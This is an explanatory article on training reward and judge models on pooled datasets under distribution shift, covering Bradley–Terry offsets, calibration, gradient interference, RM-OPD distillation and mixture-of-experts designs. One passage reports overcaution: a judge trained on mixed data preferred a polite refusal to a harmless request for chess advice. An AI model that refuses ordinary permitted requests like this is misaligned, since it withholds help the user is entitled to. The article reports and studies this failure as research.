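# Training one reward or evaluation model on many tasks and sources under distribution shift

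## How one reward model is trained on many sources, and what can shift

A reward model is a learned model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these scores where human opinions would be too slow or too expensive to collect. Researchers working on mathematical reasoning often call such a model a verifier, and the learned metrics that grade machine translations are models of the same kind.

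The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. They then have it write pairs of responses to many prompts, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data.

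A reward model can also improve answers without further training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to one prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to select the highest-scoring examples from a large pool of candidate training data and to compare systems. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) groups this literature by whether the reward is used while the language model trains, while it generates an answer, or afterwards, when it revises one.

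Reward models come in several forms. A scalar reward model is a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. A judge is a language model that evaluates a response in text and ends with a verdict. When the verdict serves as a reward, the judge is usually called a generative reward model. Wu also lists semi-scalar models, which output a critique and a number. Judges take more compute to run because they write at length, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they usually handle unfamiliar inputs better. In one comparison in that survey, a generative and a scalar model built on the same base model each picked the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems outside their training data. The generative model's picks were right 44.6% of the time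 and the scalar model's about 39%.

An outcome-level model gives one score to a whole response, and a step-level model scores each step of the reasoning. Step-level scores show where a solution goes wrong, which helps in choosing between long solutions. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, each model picked one of 1,860 GPT-4 solutions per problem, and the step-level model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-level model. But step-level labels are harder to define. Some datasets mark a step as good if it is logically correct, others if it makes a correct final answer more likely. A logically correct step that doesn't help reach the answer is good by the first rule and bad by the second, so a developer who pools the two kinds of data trains on contradictory labels.

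Pooling sources is nevertheless normal, because labels are expensive and no one dataset covers everything that people ask of a chatbot. ArmoRM, a scalar model from 2024, was trained on data from six public collections. Each source has its own prompts, response generators, annotators and labelling rules. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how much some popular sources differ. Anthropic's HH-RLHF records which of two responses a person preferred. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators per pair, while UltraFeedback derives preferences from GPT-4's ratings on several criteria. PKU-SafeRLHF compares safer responses with less safe ones.

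### The Bradley–Terry loss and the offset it leaves free

Most scalar reward models learn from pairs by way of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the form in general use. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

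P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the scores means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. If y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser, the loss on that pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.13 when the gap is 2 in the right direction and 2.13 when it is 2 in the wrong direction. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

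Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters this loss. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so r and r′ have exactly the same loss on every dataset of pairs, and no amount of such data can favour one over the other. Rafailov and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and show that the equivalence extends to reinforcement learning. The best policy under the penalised objective weights each response by an exponential of its score. Adding c(x) multiplies the weights of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to one. Best-of-N sampling is safe as well, since it compares answers to one prompt only.

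Training on pairs does not make scores comparable between prompts. Suppose a pooled model scores two answers to a mathematics question 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to a medical question 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 3 to both medical scores changes neither the loss nor which answer to each question scores higher, but a filter that keeps the top two of the four answers would then keep both medical answers instead of both mathematics answers. A fixed threshold, such as discarding everything below 1, is just as arbitrary. When each task has its own prompts, c(x) can include a separate offset for every task, and training on pairs does not align these offsets.

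In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect of training a reward model only on differences between responses to the same prompt. They trained matched versions of small Qwen3 models on HelpSteer, a collection of responses that annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version was trained only on those differences, while another also had the error in each prompt's mean score in its loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the mean term was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. But when each version selected its top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses selected without the mean term had an average rating 0.118 points lower. In a separate experiment on preference pairs, ordinary Bradley–Terry training trailed the version with the mean term by 0.180 points.

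The offset c(x) can carry useful information even though the loss leaves it free. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, which removes most of c(x) and keeps every within-prompt ranking. The quality of the selected responses fell for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the two largest losses were in models that had learned from pairs alone. Their raw scores must have carried some information about which prompts had good answers, presumably because one network scores every prompt with the same weights. The training objective does not guarantee that the scores will carry this information for a new task.

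Pairwise losses leave the offset of the scores free. A model trained on right-or-wrong labels for single responses, or on numerical ratings, is penalized for a wrong offset because its loss compares each score with a fixed target. Such a model has a different weakness when sources are pooled, because one source may rate a response 3 out of 4 where another would rate it 2.

### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

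Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled better. Random guessing gets 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect accuracy.

The gap between the two responses' scores determines the model's confidence. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, define confidence as the Bradley–Terry probability of the higher-scoring response, so it never drops below 50%. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should get about 80 right out of 100 pairs on which it is 80% confident. To calculate expected calibration error, a single measure of the mismatch, LeVine and colleagues sort the test pairs into ten equal bins by confidence, take the absolute difference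 between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 pairs and gets 48 (80%) right, and is 60% confident on another 40 pairs and gets 26 (65%) right. Its pairwise accuracy is 74%. It is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, and its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Doubling every score would double the score gap within each pair, which would change the calibration error but not the accuracy. Adding c(x) to every score would change neither, so good accuracy and calibration are not evidence that scores are comparable across prompts.

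### Prompt shift, response shift and preference shift

A labelled pair comes into being in stages, and its probability factors accordingly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use essentially this decomposition:

P(prompt) × P(responses given the prompt) × P(label given the prompt and the responses).

Each factor can differ between the training data and the data the model later evaluates. Prompt shift is a change in P(prompt), as when the training questions were about school mathematics and users ask about olympiad problems. Response shift is a change in P(responses given the prompt), as when another generator answers the same questions or reinforcement learning has altered the policy. Preference shift is a change in P(label given the prompt and the responses), so that the same two answers to the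 same question get a different verdict because the annotators or their instructions differ.

In general machine learning terms, prompt shift and response shift are both covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels does not. Preference shift corresponds to concept shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a change in the relationship between features and labels.

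Liu and colleagues classify shifts differently, into response, question and domain shift. Their response shift is the same as the one here. For example, they note that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps while Qwen models write longer answers, so a reward model fitted to one style may misjudge the other. Their question shift is a kind of prompt shift that covers changes in difficulty or wording within one subject. In domain shift, such as a move from mathematics to history, the prompts change completely, the responses change with them, and the standard for a good answer often changes too. The scheme has no separate category for preference shift, which makes it a poor guide to pooled data, where two sources can cover the same subject but differ on what counts as a good answer.

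Public datasets usually differ from one another in several ways at once. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. The two datasets also use different labelling methods. Le and colleagues, who transfer reward models from one such dataset to another, acknowledge that their design does not let them attribute a loss of accuracy to any single cause.

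### Why a change of inputs can be harmless

In theory, a reward model can handle prompt shift and response shift without any loss if two conditions hold. The model must be correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities for every prompt and every pair of responses. The training data must also have full coverage, meaning that anything that can appear later had some chance of appearing in training.

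When both conditions hold, training on any distribution with full coverage produces the same preferences, given unlimited data. On any single pair of responses, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. The distribution of prompts and responses determines how much each pair counts in the average loss. If the model can be right on every pair at once, the same parameters minimize the loss on every pair, so they also minimize the average under any weighting.

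With a finite dataset, coverage is a matter of degree. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward error under a new policy using the error on the training distribution and a coefficient that amplifies it. The coefficient grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so coverage always holds in theory. In practice, though, if a type of response had a one-in-a-million chance under the old policy and has a one-in-ten chance under the new one, a dataset of 100,000 responses from the old policy probably contains no example of it.

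Misspecification is worse, because more data does not fix it. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn a score that steadily rises or steadily falls with length. If both answers are under 200 words in nine of every ten training pairs and over 200 in the tenth, the best available fit is "longer is better", which is wrong on one pair in ten. Adding a million pairs in the same proportions would not change that fit. If a new policy then writes longer answers, so that nine pairs in ten are above 200 words, the model is wrong nine times in ten, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Training on the new mixture would have taught it "shorter is better" instead. A model whose score could rise up to 200 words and then fall would have learned both preferences from the original data.

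Ackermann and colleagues describe this in general terms, with θ° as the parameters that minimise the expected loss on the old responses and θ* as those that minimise it on the new ones. On the new responses, the expected loss of θ° is at least as high as that of θ*, and the two losses are typically equal only if the distributions are the same. Importance weighting is meant to recover θ* from the old data. It multiplies each training example's loss by how many times as likely the example is under the new distribution as under the old one.

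It is unclear how badly misspecified a network with billions of parameters is. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the model generally cannot represent the true human reward, which seems safe but leaves the size of the gap unknown. When accuracy falls on new responses, a developer cannot easily tell whether the model was unable to learn the right rule or was trained on too few examples of it. Pooling makes the cause even harder to identify, because too little capacity can also show up as cross-domain interference, where training the same parameters on one task worsens performance on another.

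### Two sources that disagree

A larger model or more data does not help with preference shift when the input does not indicate which source a pair came from. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so if two sources label the same pair in opposite ways, the model still gives that pair a single score gap. The gap with the lowest loss corresponds to the average of the two sources' preferences, weighted by how much data each contributes.

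Suppose source A supplies 70% of the training pairs, and its annotators prefer the longer answer 90% of the time. Source B supplies the other 30%, and its annotators prefer the longer answer 20% of the time. The reward model's only input is length. Across the whole pool, the longer answer wins in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 of the pairs, so the fitted model gives the longer answer a 69% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80. The model therefore always ranks the longer answer higher, even though a model trained only on source B would rank the shorter one higher.

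| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.62 |
| Two separate models | 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.38 |

A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, so on this measure the pooled model has learned little. The entire drop in accuracy is on the smaller source, where the model does far worse than chance. Which answer the model prefers also depends on the proportions of the mixture. If A's share of the training pairs fell below three sevenths, about 43%, the pooled model would switch to preferring the shorter answer everywhere, even though no annotator in either group had changed an opinion.

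The calibration figures are even more misleading. On held-out data from the same pool, the model is 69% confident and right 69% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. But it is underconfident by 21 points on A and overconfident by 49 on B. These errors cancel exactly because A makes up 70% of the pool and B 30%. A developer who tests only on the pooled mixture will see a perfectly calibrated model and won't learn about the disagreement until someone deploys it on prompts like B's.

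Real sources also differ in how often the longer response is preferred, though less sharply. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a dataset with labels based on responsible-AI criteria. Always choosing the longer response would therefore do better than chance on the helpfulness data and much worse than chance on RAIL.

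*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that influences the annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the source of a pair and the annotator's identity. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible model, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reaches the same rule for annotators who disagree.

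Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but a minority depends on the information. With invented numbers, if the 80% who don't need the grant each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and the other 20% each gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points. But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the model learns to score it lower. Training on numerical ratings would recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover it from comparisons alone, however many there are.

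They also tested the effect on HH-RLHF, in which annotators labelled half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half agreed with the annotators on 72.6% of helpfulness test pairs. Training on both halves lowered this to 68.2%, and training on the harmlessness half alone gave 49.5%, no better than guessing. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the model trained on both halves 25.1%.

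This loss is much milder than the one in the length example, probably because a model that takes the full text as input can often infer which rule applies. A request for help with a burglary looks like harmlessness data, while a request for a recipe does not. To the extent that prompts reveal their source, one scorer can learn both rules and apply each to the right prompts. Problems then arise when a prompt resembles neither source or resembles the wrong one.

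Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect such conflicts without source labels. Their model outputs a range of possible scores for each response, given as a mean and a spread, instead of a single score. The spread grows where the labels conflict. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced the share of jailbreaks that received the higher score from 25.1% with the pooled model to 13.4%, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points.

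## Training one judge on mathematics, code and safety together

Labels for mathematics, code and safety rarely contradict one another, unlike those from the two sources in the length example. The label for a mathematics pair depends on which solution is correct, for a code pair on which program works, and for a safety pair on whether a response gives harmful help or refuses a harmless request. The prompt usually shows which standard applies, so one judge could in principle learn all three. But Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *RM-OPD* that a judge trained on the three domains together was less accurate on average than three judges trained on one domain each.

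Su and colleagues trained judges with 7 billion parameters to compare two responses in a written critique before choosing A or B. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the judge writes several critiques of the same pair. A critique receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. GRPO then makes every word more likely in critiques with above-average rewards and less likely in those with below-average rewards. The training data held 74,086 labelled pairs, about 25,000 from each domain.

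### What each added domain cost

In one experiment, Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an openly available reasoning model, on increasingly broad mixtures of data. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs. Each number in brackets is the drop from the row above.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.89 | 86.58 | 86.79 |
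| Mathematics | 68.92 (−2.97) | 96.42 | 91.57 |
| Mathematics and code | 67.97 (−0.95) | 93.96 (−2.46) | 93.39 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.16 | 92.62 (−1.34) | 93.80 |

The judge in the last row improved on the base model in every column, but it scored 3.8 points lower in mathematics than the mathematics-only judge. A comparison with the base model alone would miss that loss. The two drops in the safety column have a different cause. Neither of those training mixtures contained safety data, so nothing in training rewarded the judge for keeping its safety skills.

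The drops are also small for the size of the test. RewardBench has 447 mathematics pairs, so the last drop of 1.34 points amounts to six pairs. Each mathematics score has a standard error of about one point, so chance alone could produce a drop that small.

Averages over four benchmarks per domain show a somewhat different pattern. Adding code data raised mathematics accuracy from 83.87% to 84.71%, but then adding safety data cut it to 81.76%. Code accuracy rose both times, from 68.57% to 70.50% and then to 71.75%. The clearest harm is therefore the drop in mathematics accuracy after adding safety data.

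That harm explains only part of the gap between the three-domain judge and a mathematics specialist. Su and colleagues separately trained a judge on mathematics alone, which scored 86.91% on the same four benchmarks, 5.15 points above the three-domain judge. The mathematics-only run in the mixing experiment scored 3.04 points below this specialist, although it too was trained only on mathematics. Some other difference between the runs must account for more than half of the gap.

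### How a step for one domain raises the loss on another

Su and colleagues explain the interference with gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss L_d on domain d, λ_d the weight of that domain in the mixture, and η the step size. One step on the mixture changes the parameters θ by

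Δθ = −η Σ_d λ_d g_d.

For a small step, the loss on a domain e changes by roughly the inner product ⟨g_e, Δθ⟩, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Substituting Δθ and separating out domain e's own term gives

ΔL_e ≈ −η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ_{d≠e} λ_d ⟨g_e, g_d⟩].

The term ‖g_e‖² is the squared length of domain e's gradient. It is never negative, so training on a domain lowers that domain's own loss. Training on another domain d lowers L_e if the inner product of its gradient with g_e is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. L_e rises overall if the other domains' combined effect is harmful enough to outweigh ‖g_e‖².

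Take a model with two parameters and equal weights of ½. Let the mathematics gradient be (1, 0) and the safety gradient (−1.2, 1.6). Their squared lengths are 1 and 4, and their inner product is −1.2. The changes after one step are

mathematics: −η [½ × 1 + ½ × (−1.2)] = +0.1η

safety: −η [½ × 4 + ½ × (−1.2)] = −1.4η.

The mathematics loss rises while the average of the two losses falls by 0.65η, so a developer who tracks only the average sees improvement. The rise depends on the gradients' lengths and the task weights as well as on the gradients' opposed directions. If the safety gradient had the same direction but half the length, at (−0.6, 0.8), the mathematics loss would fall by 0.2η. With the original gradients, weighting mathematics above 6/11, or about 55%, would also keep its loss from rising.

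The formula describes one small step, and studies of language models trained by reinforcement learning on several domains suggest that it leaves out a lot. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tracked the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine stayed near zero throughout training, yet mathematics performance later dropped. The gradients consistently conflicted within individual modules of the network, but the whole-model cosine concealed this. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), gradients pointed in similar directions in nine of 16 replicates, and even such cases could suffer substantial damage. Both studies concern policies, not judges. Su and colleagues support their account with falling accuracy, which is evidence of interference but does not show that opposed gradients caused it.

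Reweighting the domains may not eliminate the interference between them either. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) varied the data proportions when training policies on mixed domains and concluded that this could not eliminate it.

### Three teachers and one student

GRPO also gives a judge very little information about its critiques. A critique that reaches the right verdict by luck gets the same reward as a careful one, and every word in it gets the same training signal. RM-OPD (reward modelling via on-policy distillation) trains on each domain separately, then combines the domains using feedback on every token.

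Su and colleagues train three specialists from the same base model with GRPO, one per domain, then freeze them and use them as teachers. The student starts as a fresh copy of the base model and writes eight critiques for each pair in the pooled prompts. The training program sends the critiques to the teacher that matches the pair's domain label.

The teacher writes nothing. It computes the probability it would have given to each token in the student's critique, and the training signal for that token is

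a = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability),

with extreme values cut off at −10 and 10. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the signal is log 2 = 0.69, and training makes the token more likely in that position. If the teacher gives 0.05 and the student 0.5, the signal is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely. On average these updates lower the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's word choices are from the teacher's. Because the student writes the critiques, it gets this feedback at the points its own reasoning reaches, including after its own mistakes. This stage uses no preference labels.

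Mathematics critiques are long and made up 63.3% of the tokens, compared with 22.0% for code and 14.8% for safety, so a plain average over tokens would train the judge mostly on mathematics. RM-OPD multiplies each token's signal by its domain's target share divided by its actual share. If each domain's target share is one third, the factors are about 0.5 for mathematics, 1.5 for code and 2.3 for safety.

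The teachers also get a page of criteria that the student doesn't. The mathematics criteria call for solving the problem before comparing the answers. The code criteria call for mentally tracing both programs on edge cases, and the safety criteria count refusing a harmless request as a failure. The student learns to apply these criteria by matching the teachers, even though its own prompt includes neither the criteria nor the name of the domain.

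Su and colleagues tested the result on eight benchmarks, split by domain into 16 test sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column gives each specialist's accuracy on its own domain only.

| Base model | Untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.31 | 71.45 | 75.41 | 77.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.08 | 72.72 | 76.06 | 75.11 |

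The student beat mixed training by three to four points with both base models. With the DeepSeek model it also beat the specialists, mainly on safety.

On the RMB benchmark, both ways of combining the domains left the judge worse at safety than it was before training, a serious failure that the averages don't show. The untrained Qwen model got 78.38% of the 7,064 safety pairs right and the safety specialist got 78.95%, compared with 72.18% after mixed training and 73.85% with RM-OPD. The test set is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of these drops.

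An example from the DeepSeek judges shows a kind of mistake that RM-OPD can correct. A user asked for the best way to destroy an opponent in chess. The judge from mixed training chose a polite refusal over a line of sound chess advice. The RM-OPD judge treated the request as an ordinary chess question and chose the advice.

Removing the domain reweighting lowered the judge's score by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety, and left mathematics almost unchanged. Most of the drop on code comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench, which has 73 code pairs. The judge got 50 of them right with reweighting and 43 without.

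The criteria added 1.70 points on average over the 12 main test sets and made critiques about a quarter longer. Mixed training did not use the criteria at all. Without them, the student's lead over mixed training on those test sets shrinks from about 3.3 points to 1.6, so roughly half of the lead may come from better instructions rather than from keeping the domains separate.

Outside the three training domains, the results were mixed. On ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, RM-OPD scored 60.98%, the base model 59.43% and mixed training 58.14%. On creative writing, RM-OPD beat mixed training by 5.30 points at picking the best of several pieces but trailed it by 2.76 points at comparing two.

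The method requires knowing the domain of every training prompt. A request for code that could break into a computer belongs to both code and safety, but the router sends it to only one teacher, so the student may learn to ignore the other standard. The student also copies its teachers' confident mistakes. Developers need access to the teachers' token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models, and the current version requires teachers and student to split text into tokens the same way. Su and colleagues have tested it only on models with 7 billion parameters.

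### Earlier evidence on model size

Research on whether pooling data worsens performance predates these judges. In December 2023, Zeng, Dai and colleagues began reporting experiments in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* on scalar reward models trained on five sources: Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, chatbot conversations from OpenAssistant, web-based question answering, and summaries. At each of four model sizes, they compared one model trained on all five sources with five models trained on one source each. The table gives average accuracy and expected calibration error, both in percent.

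| Parameters | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, pooled | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 65.5 | 62.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 65.4 | 64.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 7 billion | 69.4 | 70.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 13 billion | 70.9 | 70.9 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

These accuracies are averages calculated from the paper's results for each source. Several of the averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 0.7 points.

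Pooling lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost three points but did not reduce the accuracy of the two largest. Zeng and colleagues conclude that large models have enough capacity to absorb diverse preferences. But at 13 billion parameters, the pooled model still had twice the calibration error of the separate models.

The average also hides differences between sources. At 7 billion parameters, pooling raised accuracy on web question answering, the source with the least training data, from 67.1% to 72.0%, but lowered accuracy on harmlessness from 74.8% to 72.7%. A source with little data of its own has more to gain from the others. Some broad evaluators have improved overall with pooling.

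Zeng and colleagues also proposed MORE, a training method that recalculates the weight of each source for every batch. It computes one gradient g_i per source, then chooses non-negative weights λ_i that sum to one and make the combined gradient Σ_i λ_i g_i as short as possible. In the example above, equal weights let the longer safety gradient dominate. MORE gives mathematics a weight of 0.70 and safety a weight of 0.30, so the combined gradient is about (0.35, 0.48) and both losses fall by 0.35η.

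To save computation, MORE uses only the gradients of the final layer, so it cannot detect conflicts in earlier layers. Its accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary pooling at every model size. It reduced calibration error from 5.7% to 4.6% at 7 billion parameters, but only from 5.6% to 5.0% at 13 billion. The better calibration seems to have helped when the reward models were used to train a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues had a chatbot write four answers per prompt, let each 7-billion-parameter reward model pick the best, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the picks. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on MORE's picks in 45% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinarily pooled model's picks in 32%, with the rest tied.

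### Sending each input to an expert

A developer can also avoid interference by keeping a separate model for each task, but averaging their scores works badly. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores of five separate 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 70.1% for the single pooled model. Four of the five scores come from models that learned a different task, so the developer needs a way to select the right model for each task.

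Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, built a reward model around such a selector in March 2024. The starting point was an experiment on three kinds of mostly Chinese prompts, with accuracy in percent:

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Chitchat | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Text creation | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

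The model trained on all three sources scored 2.8 to 4.7 points lower on each task than the separately trained models, even though it saw every example they saw. This evidence is weak because all of these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Quan's base model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and even human annotators agreed on just 74% of pairs.

DMoERM is a mixture of experts, a design in which different parts of a model handle different inputs. A small classifier assigns each prompt to one of five task categories, and only that category's model scores the response. Within each category, several experts score separate qualities, such as empathy and richness of content for roleplay. Each expert is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the category's model. Quan trained the adapters on labels from Ernie Bot, a commercial chatbot, which compared pairs of responses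 on one quality at a time. He then trained a small network to combine the experts' outputs into one score.

On roleplay, the combined experts reached 68% accuracy, compared with 56% for the category's ordinary reward model. Separating the tasks probably explains little of this gain, since a version of DMoERM without the task classifier came second in Quan's tests and still clearly beat the other methods. Dividing each task into qualities appears to matter more, and it also added new information through Ernie Bot's labels. However, training the model for one category took about eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model.

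Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, let the experts form without task labels. Their method keeps an existing reward model fixed and trains several small scoring heads on top, eight in the main experiments. For each response, a head outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, which expresses its uncertainty. The probability that the labelled winner w beats the loser l is then approximately

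σ((μ_w − μ_l) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_w² + s_l²))).

High uncertainty enlarges the denominator and pulls the probability towards 50%. Suppose a head scores the loser one point above the winner. With the uncertainty s at its minimum of 0.3 for both responses, the head gives the winner a 28% chance and the loss is 1.29. With s at its maximum of 5, the chance is 45% and the loss is 0.81. Training therefore increases a head's uncertainty on pairs it gets wrong. Higher uncertainty also weakens the gradient on the mean scores, from 0.70 to 0.12 in this example, so the head learns little from these pairs. Another head that already fits them can then specialise in them.

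In a second stage, Zhou and colleagues freeze the heads and train a router that weights each head based on the prompt and any stated criterion. They tested this on RPR, a dataset built so that every preference reverses under a different criterion. The heads split into opposing groups, as intended. PRISM reached 83.2% accuracy and a model with a single score reached 65.9%, but only PRISM had the stated criteria in its training data. PRISM led MiCRo, an earlier mixture of experts that also used the criteria, by one point.

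PRISM's uncertainty was on average 25% higher on RewardBench, which it had not trained on, than on a dataset it had trained on. A training program could use this uncertainty to give less weight to scores on unfamiliar inputs.

### What more sources can buy

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes learning from sources that have systematic as well as random errors. If the sources had the same preferences and differed only by random error, adding more would always help. In each of K rounds, a learner's policy and a fixed reference policy each produce an output, and M sources each label the better one. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's output may differ from an ideal judge's, but its differences over all rounds add up to at most ω. The learner's regret is the total amount by which its chance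 of beating the reference falls short of the best policy's chance.

When the learner already knows how its environment works, Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order

√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the task. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of the larger of the two terms. More sources shrink the first term and leave the second alone.

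If K is 10,000 and each source is off by half a percentage point on average, then ω = 50. Ignoring constants, four sources give 50 + 50 = 100, and a hundred sources give 10 + 50 = 60. The second term doesn't shrink as sources are added because the proof includes a case where one option is slightly better but every source labels at random, so a thousand labels are no more informative than one. Real sources may have errors that partly cancel, but a worst-case guarantee cannot rely on that.

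Treating all labels as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard algorithm that does this has regret of order ω√K. In the example, ω√K is 5,000, and the largest possible regret is 10,000. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons where its estimates are still uncertain. Setting the weights requires an upper limit on ω, and the algorithm's guarantee may fail if that limit is too low.

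Datasets with different labelling rules are an even harder case. If a source is off by a fixed amount on every comparison, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks. Extra sources do not help the learner find out how its environment responds, because they all label the same outputs. Likewise, a tenth annotator for an existing pair adds no new prompts or responses to a reward model's training data. The theory also assumes one ideal preference, while pooled datasets may contain several legitimate ones.

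### Limited capacity or contradictory labels

A larger model should reduce interference caused by limited capacity, but not interference caused by contradictory labels. Comparing model sizes is an imperfect way to distinguish the two, though, because a larger model may also be better at inferring from the text which source's rule applies.

In Zeng and colleagues' results, pooling the sources seems to have reduced accuracy because the smaller models lacked capacity, since the loss disappeared at 7 billion parameters. Calibration error was still present at 13 billion parameters, which suggests that some disagreement between the sources remained. In RPR the labels contradict each other by design, so the model needs to be told which criterion applies.

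In most of Su and colleagues' results, seven billion parameters were evidently enough to hold all three skills, and the prompts were enough to tell them apart. The RM-OPD student was the same size as the judge from mixed training and had no domain label in its prompt, yet with the DeepSeek base it matched or beat the specialists on average. The shortfall of mixed training must therefore come mostly from the training itself. Opposed gradients, rewards for the verdict alone and missing criteria could all contribute. The exception is the Qwen judge's losses on RMB safety, where the experiments do not separate the possible causes.

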